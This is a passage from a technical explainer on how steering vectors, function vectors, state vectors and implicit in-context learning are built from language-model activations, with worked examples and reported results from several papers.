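No single strength worked well across tasks. Noticeable improvements often needed a high strength, and the strength at which the text broke down varied widely by task. Injecting at only one, two or four middle layers weakened the effect in every case, which supports injecting at every layer.

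### The case for the mean difference

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue that the mean difference is the better estimator. They consider pairs with the same prompt, one with a wanted response and one with an unwanted response, and write $h_+$ and $h_-$ for the two hidden states. Their first argument concerns an ideal case in which the two always differ by the same vector:

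$$h_+ = h_- + v^*$$

Every difference is then $v^*$, so the mean recovers it exactly, including its length. They argue that PCA fails because the differences have no variance and the principal component is undefined, but this is only true of centred PCA. Uncentred PCA would recover the direction of $v^*$ exactly, up to sign, but not its length.

The second argument is a theorem that doesn't need a constant shift. Suppose we want the one vector that brings unwanted states as close as possible to their wanted counterparts, which means minimizing

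$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v \rVert^2$$

The gradient with respect to $v$ is $2v - 2\,\mathbb{E}[h_+ - h_-]$. It is zero when $v$ is the mean difference, which is the minimum because the function is convex. The theorem assumes only that the means are finite.

This argument relies on the fact that a mean minimizes squared error, so its strength depends on whether squared error is a good target. Squared error weights all directions in the hidden state equally, although later layers may be much more sensitive to some than others. A vector with slightly higher squared error could also change the model's answers more often.

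PCA turns out to be optimal for a closely related target. Suppose that each pair may move along a common direction $w$ by its own amount $a_i$, and minimize

$$\sum_i \lVert d_i - a_i w \rVert^2$$

For a given $w$, the best amount is $a_i = d_i \cdot w$, which leaves an error of $\lVert d_i \rVert^2 - (d_i \cdot w)^2$. Minimizing the total error therefore means maximizing the sum of squared scores $(d_i \cdot w)^2$, which gives the uncentred principal component. The disagreement is about whether the demonstrations share a shift, or only an axis along which each moves by its own amount, possibly backwards. The first assumption better matches how these vectors are used, because plain addition gives every query the same shift.

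### What the comparison found

Im and Li tested the methods on a 7B Llama chat model and seven behaviours from datasets of two-option questions. All methods read and changed the residual stream at layer 13, and a validation set determined a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 for each vector. The classifier method trains a linear classifier to tell wanted from unwanted states and uses its weights as the direction. The figures are the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour:

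| Behaviour | Mean difference | PCA of differences | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 68.9% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Accepting correction | 85.7% | 64.3% | 79.5% |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision-theory puzzle) | 65.1% | 50.8% | 54.0% |
| Refusal | 87.5% | 64.5% | 79.2% |
| Awareness of being an AI | 64.9% | 36.2% | 40.3% |
| Survival instinct | 61.7% | 54.5% | 43.1% |
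| Wealth seeking | 63.8% | 53.7% | 55.8% |

The mean difference scores highest on every behaviour, averaging 71% compared with 53% for PCA and 56% for the classifier. It also works best when the vectors are subtracted. On refusal, adding the mean difference gives 87.5% and subtracting it gives 23.3%. The principal component hardly affects the model in either direction, giving 64.5% when added and 63.0% when subtracted.

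This gap probably overstates how bad the principal component's direction is. Im and Li scale the component to length 1 and multiply it by at most 3, so its length never exceeds 3. The mean difference keeps its natural length and can then be tripled. If differences at layer 13 are typically much longer than 1, the principal component was too short to have much effect, whatever its direction. Im and Li attribute the classifier's weaker results to its short vectors.

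The principal component also pointed in the wrong direction, at least for accepting correction. When Im and Li plotted the hidden states for this behaviour, the mean difference separated the wanted states from the unwanted ones. The principal component was almost perpendicular to the direction along which the two groups differed, so it did not separate them.

The design of the questions may explain why. Both texts in a pair contain the same question but end in different answer letters. If the wanted answer is A in about half of the pairs and B in the rest, each difference is the behaviour plus or minus the difference between the two letters, as in the (2, 1), (2, −1) example with the answer letter on the second axis. Averaging cancels the letter difference, but PCA may well return it as the main direction. Detoxification pairs have no such regular alternation, so PCA might do better on them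 than these results suggest.

Im and Li also tested open-ended questions, using pairs that contained full answers, and had GPT-4 rate how strongly each response showed the behaviour. They compared the rating after adding each vector with the rating after subtracting it. The mean difference again beat PCA on all seven behaviours, but the multipliers were now fixed at 1 and −1, which makes the length problem even worse. The classifier beat the mean difference on three behaviours, by a large margin on accepting correction (7.58 points against 2.28).

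On questions where the model already favoured the wanted answer, adding the mean-difference vector also lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 points. The classifier's vector raised it for all seven, by 1 to 12 points. The theorem doesn't rule out this drop, because its target only concerns moving unwanted states, and a state that already contains the shift receives it a second time. In-context vectors carry the same risk when a query is already polite, since the factor $s$ can strengthen the shift but never reduces it below λ.

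### When a principal component could still be better

Researchers have not settled on one method for building vectors. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls the difference of means "the standard recipe", while *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses the difference of means, PCA and a classifier.

PCA can produce vectors that work. Siddique and colleagues used PCA, their toolkit's default, on Mistral 7B Instruct with 150 prompts designed to elicit stereotypes. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 10, with 10 the most stereotypical. For race, the average rating fell from 7.1 to 2.2 with the vector, compared with 5.0 when they asked the model to be fair. For gender, the two methods did about equally well, at 4.3 with the vector and 4.5 with the request. They didn't test the mean difference on the same prompts. In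 the example they print, the steered model refuses to write the requested story, so some of the improvement may come from refusals.

PCA has an advantage over the mean difference when nobody knows which text in each pair shows the wanted behaviour. If the order is random, the differences might be (2, 0), (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Their mean is zero, but PCA still finds the first axis, and a single labelled pair then determines the sign. Demonstrations come with a known order, though, so this advantage rarely matters for task vectors.

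Uneven demonstrations are a more relevant case. Suppose one rewrite is much more polite than its original, while three others barely change the tone and are slightly longer. If the first coordinate is politeness and the second is length, the differences are (8, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 1). Their mean is (2, 0.75), which is 21 degrees away from the politeness axis. Uncentred PCA returns that axis exactly, because it squares the scores and so gives the strongest pair the most weight. This also lets one badly written pair with a large difference dominate the component, and with only five demonstrations there is little to outweigh it.

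## How does causal mediation choose the attention heads for a function vector?

Averaging and PCA both start from whole hidden states, whereas Todd and colleagues first select a few attention heads. They choose these heads with causal mediation analysis, changing the last-token output of one head at a time and measuring how the probability of the correct answer changes.

### Scoring one head at a time

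GPT-J has 448 attention heads, 16 in each of its 28 layers. For each task $t$, Todd and colleagues collect a set $P_t$ of 100 ten-shot prompts that the model answers correctly. They then average the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token of these prompts:

$$\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

The next step uses 25 shuffled-label prompts per task. The researchers run the model on such a prompt, $\tilde p$, and record the probability of the correct answer $y$. They then run it again, this time replacing the output of a single head with that head's average from the correct prompts. The later layers run as usual and can respond to the change. The difference in probability is the head's causal indirect effect:

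$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$. The effect is indirect because it measures only how correct demonstrations influence the answer through this one head.

Averaging over the set $\tilde P_t$ of shuffled prompts for each task, and then over the set $T$ of tasks, gives the average indirect effect:

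$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|} \sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t} \text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)$$

For GPT-J, $T$ contains 18 tasks. On each one, the model does better with ten demonstrations than it would by always giving the most common answer. Scoring every head on every prompt takes about 200,000 modified runs.

Suppose a model has only three heads, and we score them on one antonym prompt and one capitals prompt, both with shuffled labels. With no replacement, the model gives "slow" a probability of 0.10 and "Paris" a probability of 0.20. Replacing one head at a time gives these invented results:

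| Head replaced | Probability of "slow" | Effect | Probability of "Paris" | Effect | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| B | 0.16 | +0.06 | 0.34 | +0.14 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

If we keep two heads, they are A and B.

### From scores to a vector

The function vector for a task is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs on that task. With $S$ for the set of selected heads,

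$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in S} \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

If the average outputs on correct antonym prompts are (0, 2) for A, (1, 1) for B and (6, 0) for C, the antonym vector is (0, 2) + (1, 1) = (1, 3). The capitals vector uses the same two heads, but with their average outputs on capitals prompts. So a new task needs new averages but can reuse the ranking of heads.

Todd and colleagues use 10 heads for GPT-J because accuracy on most of the 18 tasks levels off at about that number, although a few tasks keep improving with more. For larger models they increase the number roughly in proportion to the total:

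| Model | Heads in the model | Heads selected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 448 | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 2,816 | 50 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 |

No single head has a large effect. In GPT-J, the most influential head raises the probability of the correct answer by about 5.3 percentage points on average. The highest average is about 4.7 points in Llama 2 7B and 3.7 points in Llama 2 70B.

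The selected heads are spread over many layers, but the method adds the sum of their average outputs to the hidden state at a single layer (layer 9 for GPT-J). One of the ten heads selected for GPT-J is in layer 24, so its output is added 15 layers earlier than in a normal run. This seems to do little harm. When Todd and colleagues instead added each head's average output at its own layer, the results were about the same overall, though English to French was worse and past tense was better.

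### How well function vectors work

The main results are averages over the same six tasks as before, now with two larger models as well:

| Model | Shuffled labels, no vector | Shuffled labels, function vector | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

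The evaluation includes only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so the vector recovers about 55% of the few-shot gain on zero-shot prompts in GPT-J and 82% in Llama 2 70B. Each model is therefore tested on its own set of queries. Llama 2 70B probably answers more of the hard queries with demonstrations, in which case its lead over GPT-J is, if anything, understated.

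The function vector's accuracy varies a lot by task. In GPT-J, it reaches 83.2% on capitals but 19.7% on past tense. It has little effect on synonyms, sentiment, matching athletes to their sports, or putting a word's first letter in lower case. On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy averages 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested function vectors on shuffled-label prompts for 40 tasks and included a control that summed the outputs of randomly chosen heads. In most of their 12 models, the vector from the top 2% of heads restored most of the model's accuracy with correct labels. The exception was Pythia 2.8B. They suspect the cause is its small attention heads, which have 80 dimensions each compared with 128 in similar models, but they call this evidence preliminary.

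### Why a few heads can beat the whole hidden state

The function vector's lead over the average hidden state probably comes partly from the choice of layer, but the function vector also excludes all the MLP outputs, the model's standard vector for the last token, and the outputs of the other 438 heads.

In the three-head example, head C contributes (6, 0) on every antonym prompt and has no effect on the answer. Including C would change the vector from (1, 3) to (7, 3), so most of its length would be irrelevant to the task. C probably adds something close to (6, 0) on the zero-shot prompt too, so including it in the vector would double that contribution, as adding the average hidden state does.

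Selection keeps or removes whole heads, so it can't remove unwanted parts of a selected head's output. The causal indirect effect measures the effect of replacing a head's output on a shuffled-label prompt with its average output on correct prompts. But the function vector sums the selected heads' full averages, not just the changes. If part of a selected head's output is the same whatever the labels are, the vector includes that part too. Summing only the changes would remove it, but would also remove the form of the answer, as subtracting a mean over shuffled-label prompts does.

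Another mismatch is that the method scores heads on shuffled-label prompts but adds the selected heads' outputs to zero-shot prompts. A head that mainly conveys "answer with one adjective" would score close to zero, because the shuffled prompt already conveys that, but it might be very useful when the prompt is only "fast →". This could be one reason function vectors recover much more of the few-shot gain on shuffled-label prompts (85% in GPT-J) than on zero-shot ones.

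### What the vector makes the model do

Using the same function vector for every query gives 48.2% accuracy on antonyms in GPT-J, even though no single direction turns every word into its opposite.

Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a computation in later layers that finds the opposite of the query. Results on sequences that loop back to the start support this conclusion. With the vector for "next item", GPT-J outputs "Monday" for "Sunday", "January" for "December" and "a" for "z". Without it, the model repeats each query.

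The vector may instead just make a set of plausible answers more likely. When read as a final hidden state, the capitals vector favours names such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To test this explanation, Todd and colleagues optimized new vectors to favour the same top 100 words to the same degree. With these vectors, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 58.1% on capitals, so a list of likely words seems to account for much of the capitals vector's effect. On antonyms, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. Matching the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 words worked better than matching the top 100 on five of the six tasks, but never as well as the function vector.

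Function vectors can also be combined, to some extent. For a list of countries, adding the vectors for "copy the last country" and "name the capital of the first country", then subtracting the vector for "copy the first country", should give a vector for "name the capital of the last country". In GPT-J this combined vector scores 60%, compared with 15% for a function vector extracted from demonstrations of the task and 32% for ten demonstrations. (These figures include queries that the model gets wrong with demonstrations.) The same arithmetic does badly on translating the last word into French, where the combined vector scores 6% and the extracted one scores 16%.

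### Heads that help only together

Scoring heads one at a time can miss the most useful ones. For example, two more heads, D and E, might have outputs that are useful only in combination. Replacing either one alone would leave the probability of "slow" at 0.10, but replacing both would raise it to 0.60. Each head would have a causal indirect effect of zero, so both would rank below A and B, even though D and E would be the best pair to choose.

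Testing every pair of heads would solve this case, but GPT-J has about 100,000 pairs, over 200 times the number of single heads. Testing every subset is infeasible.

In *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of both Todd's and Hendel's methods, and search for a whole set of heads at once. Their model, MAE-VQGAN, receives an image grid with an example input, its output and a new query image, and fills in the empty fourth square. The task might be to separate an object from its background or to add colour.

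Their search gives each position $i$ in the model (a head at a particular token or group of tokens) a number $\theta_i$, which sets the probability $\sigma(\theta_i)$ of including that position. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. All the $\theta_i$ start at −1, so each position starts with a 27% chance. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random set $z$ of positions, each with its own probability.
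2. Run the model on a query image without the example, and replace the head outputs at the chosen positions with their averages for the task.
3. Measure the loss $L(z)$, meaning how far the result is from the correct image.
4. Adjust the $\theta_i$ so that sets with a low loss become more likely.

The last step uses an algorithm called REINFORCE, which rests on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[L(z)] = \mathbb{E}\big[L(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\big]$$

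where $p_\theta(z)$ is the probability of drawing $z$. For one position, the derivative of $\log p_\theta(z)$ is $1 - \sigma(\theta_i)$ if the draw includes it and $-\sigma(\theta_i)$ if not. Averaged over many draws, gradient descent therefore raises $\theta_i$ when including the position tends to go with a lower loss. D and E would appear together in about 7% of the early draws. Those draws would have a clearly lower loss, so both probabilities would rise, which in turn would make the pair appear together more often.

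The search makes 600 updates, each using 32 draws for each of 10 images, so one task takes 192,000 runs. Scoring all of GPT-J's heads on 18 tasks takes about as many.

For segmentation, higher scores are better. The other three rows give errors, so lower is better:

| Task | Model with one example | Heads from causal mediation | Heads from joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.338 | 0.230 | 0.353 |
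| Brightening dark images | 0.685 | 0.825 | 0.458 |
| Adding colour | 0.618 | 0.895 | 0.453 |
| Filling in a missing region | 0.550 | 1.750 | 0.480 |

The joint search beats both alternatives on all four tasks, and causal mediation does worse than the original model on each. However, the causal mediation baseline replaces the top 25% of activations, whereas Todd and colleagues select about 2% of a language model's heads. With so many replacements, some probably hurt performance, so a smaller set might have scored better.

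Hojel and colleagues also tried the search on Llama 2 7B, with three of Todd's tasks:

| Task | Zero-shot | Ten demonstrations | Causal mediation | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark to country | 0% | 88.0% | 69.1% | 86.3% |
| Present to past tense | 8.4% | 96.7% | 88.0% | 98.3% |
| Country to capital | 4.7% | 95.1% | 82.5% | 95.2% |

On capitals, causal mediation recovers 86% of the few-shot gain, and the joint search recovers all of it. Other differences between the methods make it hard to say how much of this improvement comes from heads that only help together. The joint search trains directly on the correct answers to zero-shot queries, while causal mediation scores heads on shuffled-label prompts. The joint search also keeps each average at its own position in the model instead of summing them into one vector. Hojel and colleagues describe the causal mediation figures as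 previously reported results, so the two methods may have been tested on different queries. A cleaner comparison would change only how the heads are chosen and keep the number of heads and the injection the same.

### Heads that work against the answer

Averaging over tasks can also hide that a head helps some tasks and hurts others. A head that raises the probability of the right answer by 0.10 on capitals and lowers it by 0.10 on antonyms has an average effect of zero. A head with effects of +0.30 on capitals and −0.10 on antonyms averages +0.10 and would probably be selected, and its output would then make the antonym vector worse. Todd and colleagues found that the most influential heads in GPT-J were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that such reversals are not typical among the top ten.

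Heads that suppress the correct answer seem to occur among function-vector heads more broadly. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied candidate heads in three Pythia models on two families of rules, and separated "writers", which support the correct answer, from "cancellers", which suppress it. Removing the cancellers improved accuracy on new prompts by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. Some cancellers supported the correct answer on a different task. Wang also found that the two groups' effects can nearly cancel, so a small total effect is poor evidence that a set of heads is unimportant.

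This is a reason to choose heads separately for each task. But each new task then needs its own round of scoring, and each head's score is based on far fewer prompts.

### Are these just induction heads?

Before function vectors, the leading explanation of in-context learning involved induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token right after it, and makes that token more likely to come next. In "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", an induction head at the last arrow would attend to "cold" and "small" because they follow the earlier arrows. Copying either word would give a wrong answer here, but copying would often help in a task with only a few possible labels.

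Like induction heads, the function-vector heads in GPT-J attend mostly to the demonstrations' outputs, so the two kinds are hard to tell apart on few-shot prompts. Todd and colleagues therefore measured attention on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the model has to copy to predict the next token. Only three of the ten heads showed clear induction behaviour.

Yin and Steinhardt made the comparison on a larger scale, with seven Pythia models (70M to 6.9B), four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention in repeated random sequences, and a function-vector score, the average indirect effect described above. The top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores are still related. In most models, a typical function-vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for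 induction, and a typical induction head ranks about as high on the function-vector score.

They then disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured accuracy with ten demonstrations. They disabled each head by replacing its output with its average over all tasks, which keeps the output at a normal size but removes anything specific to the current task. They used 26 tasks to score the heads and 19 others to measure accuracy.

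Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads, and that the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, Pythia 70M, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Disabling induction heads did more damage than disabling random heads, but mostly because some induction heads also scored high as function-vector heads. When the top 2% of function-vector heads were spared, disabling induction heads in models above 1B parameters did about as little damage as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially when the top induction heads were spared.

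A high causal indirect effect means that a head's output can help when the demonstrations are useless. The ablations suggest that the model also depends on these heads when the demonstrations are good, which the scores alone can't show. The comparison with induction heads favors the function-vector heads, though, because Yin and Steinhardt chose the function-vector heads for raising the probability of correct answers in few-shot prompts and the induction heads for where they attend. Using different tasks for scoring and testing doesn't remove this advantage.

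Crosbie and Shutova (2025) reach a different conclusion in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, as their title suggests. Besides disabling heads, they block the specific attention patterns that induction relies on. Yin and Steinhardt attribute earlier results of this kind to heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector heads. They also point out that the original case for induction heads used a different measure, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, disabling induction heads does more damage than disabling function-vector heads in models above 345M parameters.

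During training of the Pythia models, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads start out with high induction scores, which decline as their function-vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy begins to improve when the induction heads appear, so induction probably matters early in training, even if large trained models rely on it much less.

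### Visual relations

Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, applied Todd's method to two models that take images and text, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Each demonstration is an image with one object's name as the input and another's as the output, such as the object above it. Instead of shuffling labels, they drew each demonstration's answer from a different relation (above, below, left and right), so that the prompt favoured none of them. They chose the top 10 heads separately for each relation.

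Accuracy peaked with 6 to 12 heads and then fell as they added more. In GPT-J it had only levelled off.

The extracted vectors were only slightly better than demonstrations. On artificial images of objects that were not used to build the vectors, Qwen3-VL scored 23.3% with the vector and 21.3% with four demonstrations. Both scores are close to chance, which is about 20% because each image contains five objects besides the query. OpenFlamingo scored 11% with the vector and 9.4% with demonstrations.

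Fu and colleagues combined four basic vectors to handle diagonal relations such as "above left". They injected each vector in turn on one solved example and weighted it by the probability the model assigned to the right answer. They then applied the weighted sum to a new image. Qwen3-VL scored 45.1% with this method, compared with 28.7% with four demonstrations.

They also fine-tuned the extracted vectors by gradient descent on 1,000 labelled examples, keeping the model's weights frozen. This raised Qwen3-VL's score on the unfamiliar objects from 23.3% to 72.2%. The model can therefore perform much better on this task with a single vector added at one layer than it does with the sum of the ten selected heads.

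## How do state vectors and implicit in-context learning combine activations from many demonstrations?

A last-token task vector comes from a single arrow in the prompt, and its quality depends heavily on the dummy query before that arrow. Two methods from 2024 use more of what the model computes from the demonstrations. The state vector, from Li, Liu and colleagues, averages activations at several arrows in one prompt. Implicit in-context learning (I2CL), from Li, Xu and colleagues, averages activations across demonstrations that the model processes one at a time.

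### Reading attention at an arrow

To build a state vector, run the model on "hot → cold, big → small, tall →" and save the combined output of the attention heads at the last arrow in each of the first L layers. Joined end to end, these outputs form the state vector:

$$V = a^1 \,\Vert\, a^2 \,\Vert \cdots \Vert\, a^L$$

To use it, run the model on "fast →" and replace the arrow's attention outputs in the first L layers with the saved ones.

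In this plain form, the state vector has exactly the same effect as the last-token task vector. Every arrow token enters the model with the same embedding. If the first layer's attention output also matches the few-shot run, so does the hidden state after that layer. The same reasoning applies to each layer up to L, where the arrow has the hidden state that Hendel's method inserts directly.

The two approaches differ only when the saved activations are averaged. Averaged hidden states go straight to the later layers, while averaged attention outputs go through the first L layers, where the MLPs recompute their outputs in response.

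Li, Liu and colleagues use a development set to choose L for each task. On Llama 2 7B, average accuracy rises until layer 14 of 32 and then falls. They suspect that later layers add noise from the dummy query's answer ("short" in this example).

### Inner and momentum optimization

Every arrow in a few-shot prompt has its own state vector $V_i$, and each comes after a different input. Inner optimization is simply their mean:

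$$\bar V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i$$

With ten demonstrations, Li, Liu and colleagues average only the last seven vectors, because the early arrows have too few completed pairs before them (the first has none).

Momentum optimization starts from the differences between neighbouring arrows, which should reflect the effect of one more demonstration:

$$E_i = V_i - V_{i-1}, \qquad \hat V = \bar V + \text{opt}(E_2, \dots, E_n)$$

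The function opt is a momentum update, which keeps part of each earlier step when it computes the next. The published equations don't define it further, but the usual form is

$$M_i = 0.5\,M_{i-1} + E_i$$

with $M_1 = 0$. The factor 0.5 is the one that Li, Liu and colleagues chose from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. We will take the last $M_i$ as the output of opt.

Suppose three arrows have the state vectors (2, 1), (3, −2) and (4, 1), where the first number is the task signal and the second is a trace of the input before the arrow. Their mean is (3, 0). The differences between consecutive vectors are (1, −3) and (1, 3), so the momentum step is 0.5 × (1, −3) + (1, 3) = (1.5, 1.5).

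| Vector | Result |
|---|---|
| Last arrow only | (4, 1) |
| Mean of the three arrows | (3, 0) |
| Mean plus momentum step | (4.5, 1.5) |

Averaging removes the trace of the input but weakens the task signal, because fewer demonstrations precede the earlier arrows. Momentum restores the signal by continuing its upward trend, but it also brings the trace back.

The trace returns because, under this form of momentum, the result equals

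$$\hat V = \tfrac{4}{3}V_3 - \tfrac{1}{6}V_2 - \tfrac{1}{6}V_1$$

With seven arrows, the last one still has a weight of 8/7, so the result should depend on the dummy query about as much as the plain state vector does. But the published results vary little between runs after the momentum step, so the released code may take a smaller step than this.

### How much each step contributes

Li, Liu and colleagues tested 12 datasets, covering word forms, translation, factual knowledge and news topics. These are the average zero-shot accuracies:

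| Method | Llama 2 7B | Share of few-shot gain recovered | GPT-J | Share of few-shot gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 0.2% | – | 5.2% | – |
| Last-token task vector (plain state vector) | 69.4% | 83% | 41.4% | 53% |
| Inner optimization | 76.0% | 91% | 47.8% | 63% |
| Inner and momentum optimization | 76.3% | 92% | 49.7% | 66% |
| Ten demonstrations | 83.1% | – | 73.1% | – |

Most of the improvement comes from the averaging step. On Llama 2, momentum adds 0.3 points. In a preliminary experiment, momentum without the averaging step gave no improvement on average.

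The mean helps most on tasks where the vector from a single arrow token is unreliable. For naming the country of a landmark, the plain vector scores 57.8% on Llama 2, with a standard deviation of 26.3 points across runs. Inner optimization raises the score to 81.0% and cuts the standard deviation to 1.7. On capitals, where the plain vector already scores 92.8%, the mean adds only about a point. When Li, Liu and colleagues tried 100 different sets of demonstrations and 100 dummy queries, accuracy varied more with the dummy query than with the demonstrations. This fits the explanation that averaging works by cancelling out traces of particular inputs.

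A state vector can also be injected while the demonstrations remain in the prompt. In this setting, the fully optimized vector scores 83.8% on Llama 2 and 74.4% on GPT-J, each about one percentage point above the demonstrations alone.

### Is this really gradient descent?

The names of the two steps come from an analogy between attention and training. If we leave out the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that sum to one, and a scaling factor, the attention output at the last arrow is approximately

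$$a \approx \Big(W_{\text{ZSL}} + \sum_i (W_V x_i)(W_K x_i)^\top\Big) q$$

The $x_i$ are the hidden states of the demonstration tokens, $q$ is the vector used to score other tokens for the arrow, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ are fixed matrices. $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ collects the same products for the tokens a zero-shot prompt would contain.

Compare this with a step of gradient descent on a linear layer with weights $W$. If the layer has inputs $z_i$, the step changes its weights by

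$$\Delta W = \sum_i e_i z_i^\top$$

where $e_i$ is the error signal for example $i$, multiplied by the learning rate. The two sums have the same form, with $W_K x_i$ as the training input and $W_V x_i$ as the error. On this view, each demonstration token updates a weight matrix, and a state vector resembles a set of trained parameters. Averaging the parameters of several trained models often improves them, which is what suggested inner optimization.

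The analogy is loose, however. Any sum of products of two vectors has this form, and nothing shows that $W_V x_i$ is the error of an actual loss function. Softmax attention also weakens the analogy, because each new demonstration reduces the attention available for the others.

A further problem is that the state vector contains the output $a$, not the matrix that multiplies $q$. If $W_i$ is the whole matrix at arrow $i$, the difference between neighbouring arrows is

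$$a_i - a_{i-1} = (W_i - W_{i-1})\,q_i + W_{i-1}(q_i - q_{i-1})$$

Only the first term involves the change in the matrix. The second arises because the two arrows follow different inputs, and it would be nonzero even if the model learned nothing from the new demonstration.

If state vectors behaved like trained parameters, other standard optimizers should also improve them. Li, Liu and colleagues replaced momentum with three others on six datasets. Accuracy fell from 65.2% with momentum to 11.7% with Adagrad, 6.7% with Adam and 0.8% with RMSprop, compared with about 53% for the plain state vector. They didn't search the settings thoroughly, so better results may be possible. But these optimizers scale each coordinate's step by the size of its past gradients, so coordinates that barely matter can move as far as important ones.

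Without simplifying attention, Dherin and colleagues later derived a related result that context acts like a small change to the model's weights. This gives the general idea firmer support but doesn't explain why momentum in particular should help.

A simpler explanation is that the state vectors drift in a consistent direction as demonstrations accumulate, and momentum just extrapolates this drift. When Li, Liu and colleagues plotted the vectors, those from the same position in the prompt formed clusters. The first position was an outlier, and later clusters shifted steadily.

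### More examples than fit in a prompt

For larger sets of examples, Li, Liu and colleagues propose a divide-and-conquer scheme. With 100 examples, it could work like this:

1. Divide the examples at random into ten groups of ten.
2. In each group, use one input as the dummy query and the other nine examples as demonstrations, and save the state vector at the last arrow.
3. Pair the ten dummy queries with their correct outputs, and put these pairs into a new prompt that ends in another dummy query.
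4. Run the model on this prompt, replacing the attention outputs at each pair's arrow with the state vector from its group.
5. Save the state vector at the final arrow.

No prompt contains more than about ten examples, but the final arrow can use information from all 100 through the arrows before it. An alternative is to average the ten group vectors. In the main experiment, on four datasets, both methods initially performed worse than ordinary in-context learning but improved as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100. Divide-and-conquer was worse than averaging with few examples but better with many. This may be because attention can give the groups different weights, while an average treats them equally.

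### Encoding each demonstration separately

In a sentiment task, each text that I2CL encodes has the form "Review: … Sentiment: positive". The method averages the last token's combined attention output $a$ and MLP output $m$ at every layer over the $N$ demonstrations:

$$\bar a_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{i,\ell}, \qquad \bar m_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_{i,\ell}$$

For Llama 2 7B, this gives 64 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. When the model later processes a query without demonstrations, the update at every token and layer becomes

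$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + (\lambda^a_\ell \bar a_\ell + \beta^a_\ell a_\ell) + (\lambda^m_\ell \bar m_\ell + \beta^m_\ell m_\ell)$$

The four coefficients per layer start at λ = 0.1 and β = 1, so the model at first runs almost normally with a little of each average added. Calibration then adjusts them by gradient descent to make the demonstrations' correct labels more probable:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, \bar a, \bar m, \lambda, \beta)$$

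During calibration, the method also adds a little random noise to the hidden states so that the coefficients don't fit the examples too closely.

Implicit in-context learning extracts the averages from the model's activations and then trains the coefficients. Training the 128 coefficients for Llama 2 7B takes one or two minutes on a single A100 GPU. It uses the same labelled examples as the averages, usually five per class.

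### What calibration contributes

Li, Xu and colleagues replaced the averages with random noise and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy across nine classification datasets fell to 34.6%, below the zero-shot score of 58.1%, so the extracted activations are necessary.

The link between inputs and labels, though, seems to come mostly from calibration. Giving the demonstrations random labels before computing the averages made little difference, but using random labels during calibration stopped the method from working. This makes sense because the model processes each demonstration alone and the average mixes all the classes. The average can easily contain the topic, the format and the possible labels, but it is less clear how it could record which inputs belong to which label.

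Li, Xu and colleagues also tested I2CL on an artificial task. The inputs were random letters, special characters or numbers, and the labels were A, B and C, so the model could not guess the mapping from the meaning of the labels. Llama 2 scored 32.6% zero-shot, 66.2% with demonstrations and 86.5% with I2CL. When they kept the coefficients but computed new averages from other demonstrations, accuracy was still 86.4%. Without calibration, the method is much weaker. In the later benchmark by Kwon and colleagues, I2CL with its default coefficients scored only about three points above zero-shot on Llama 3.1 8B.

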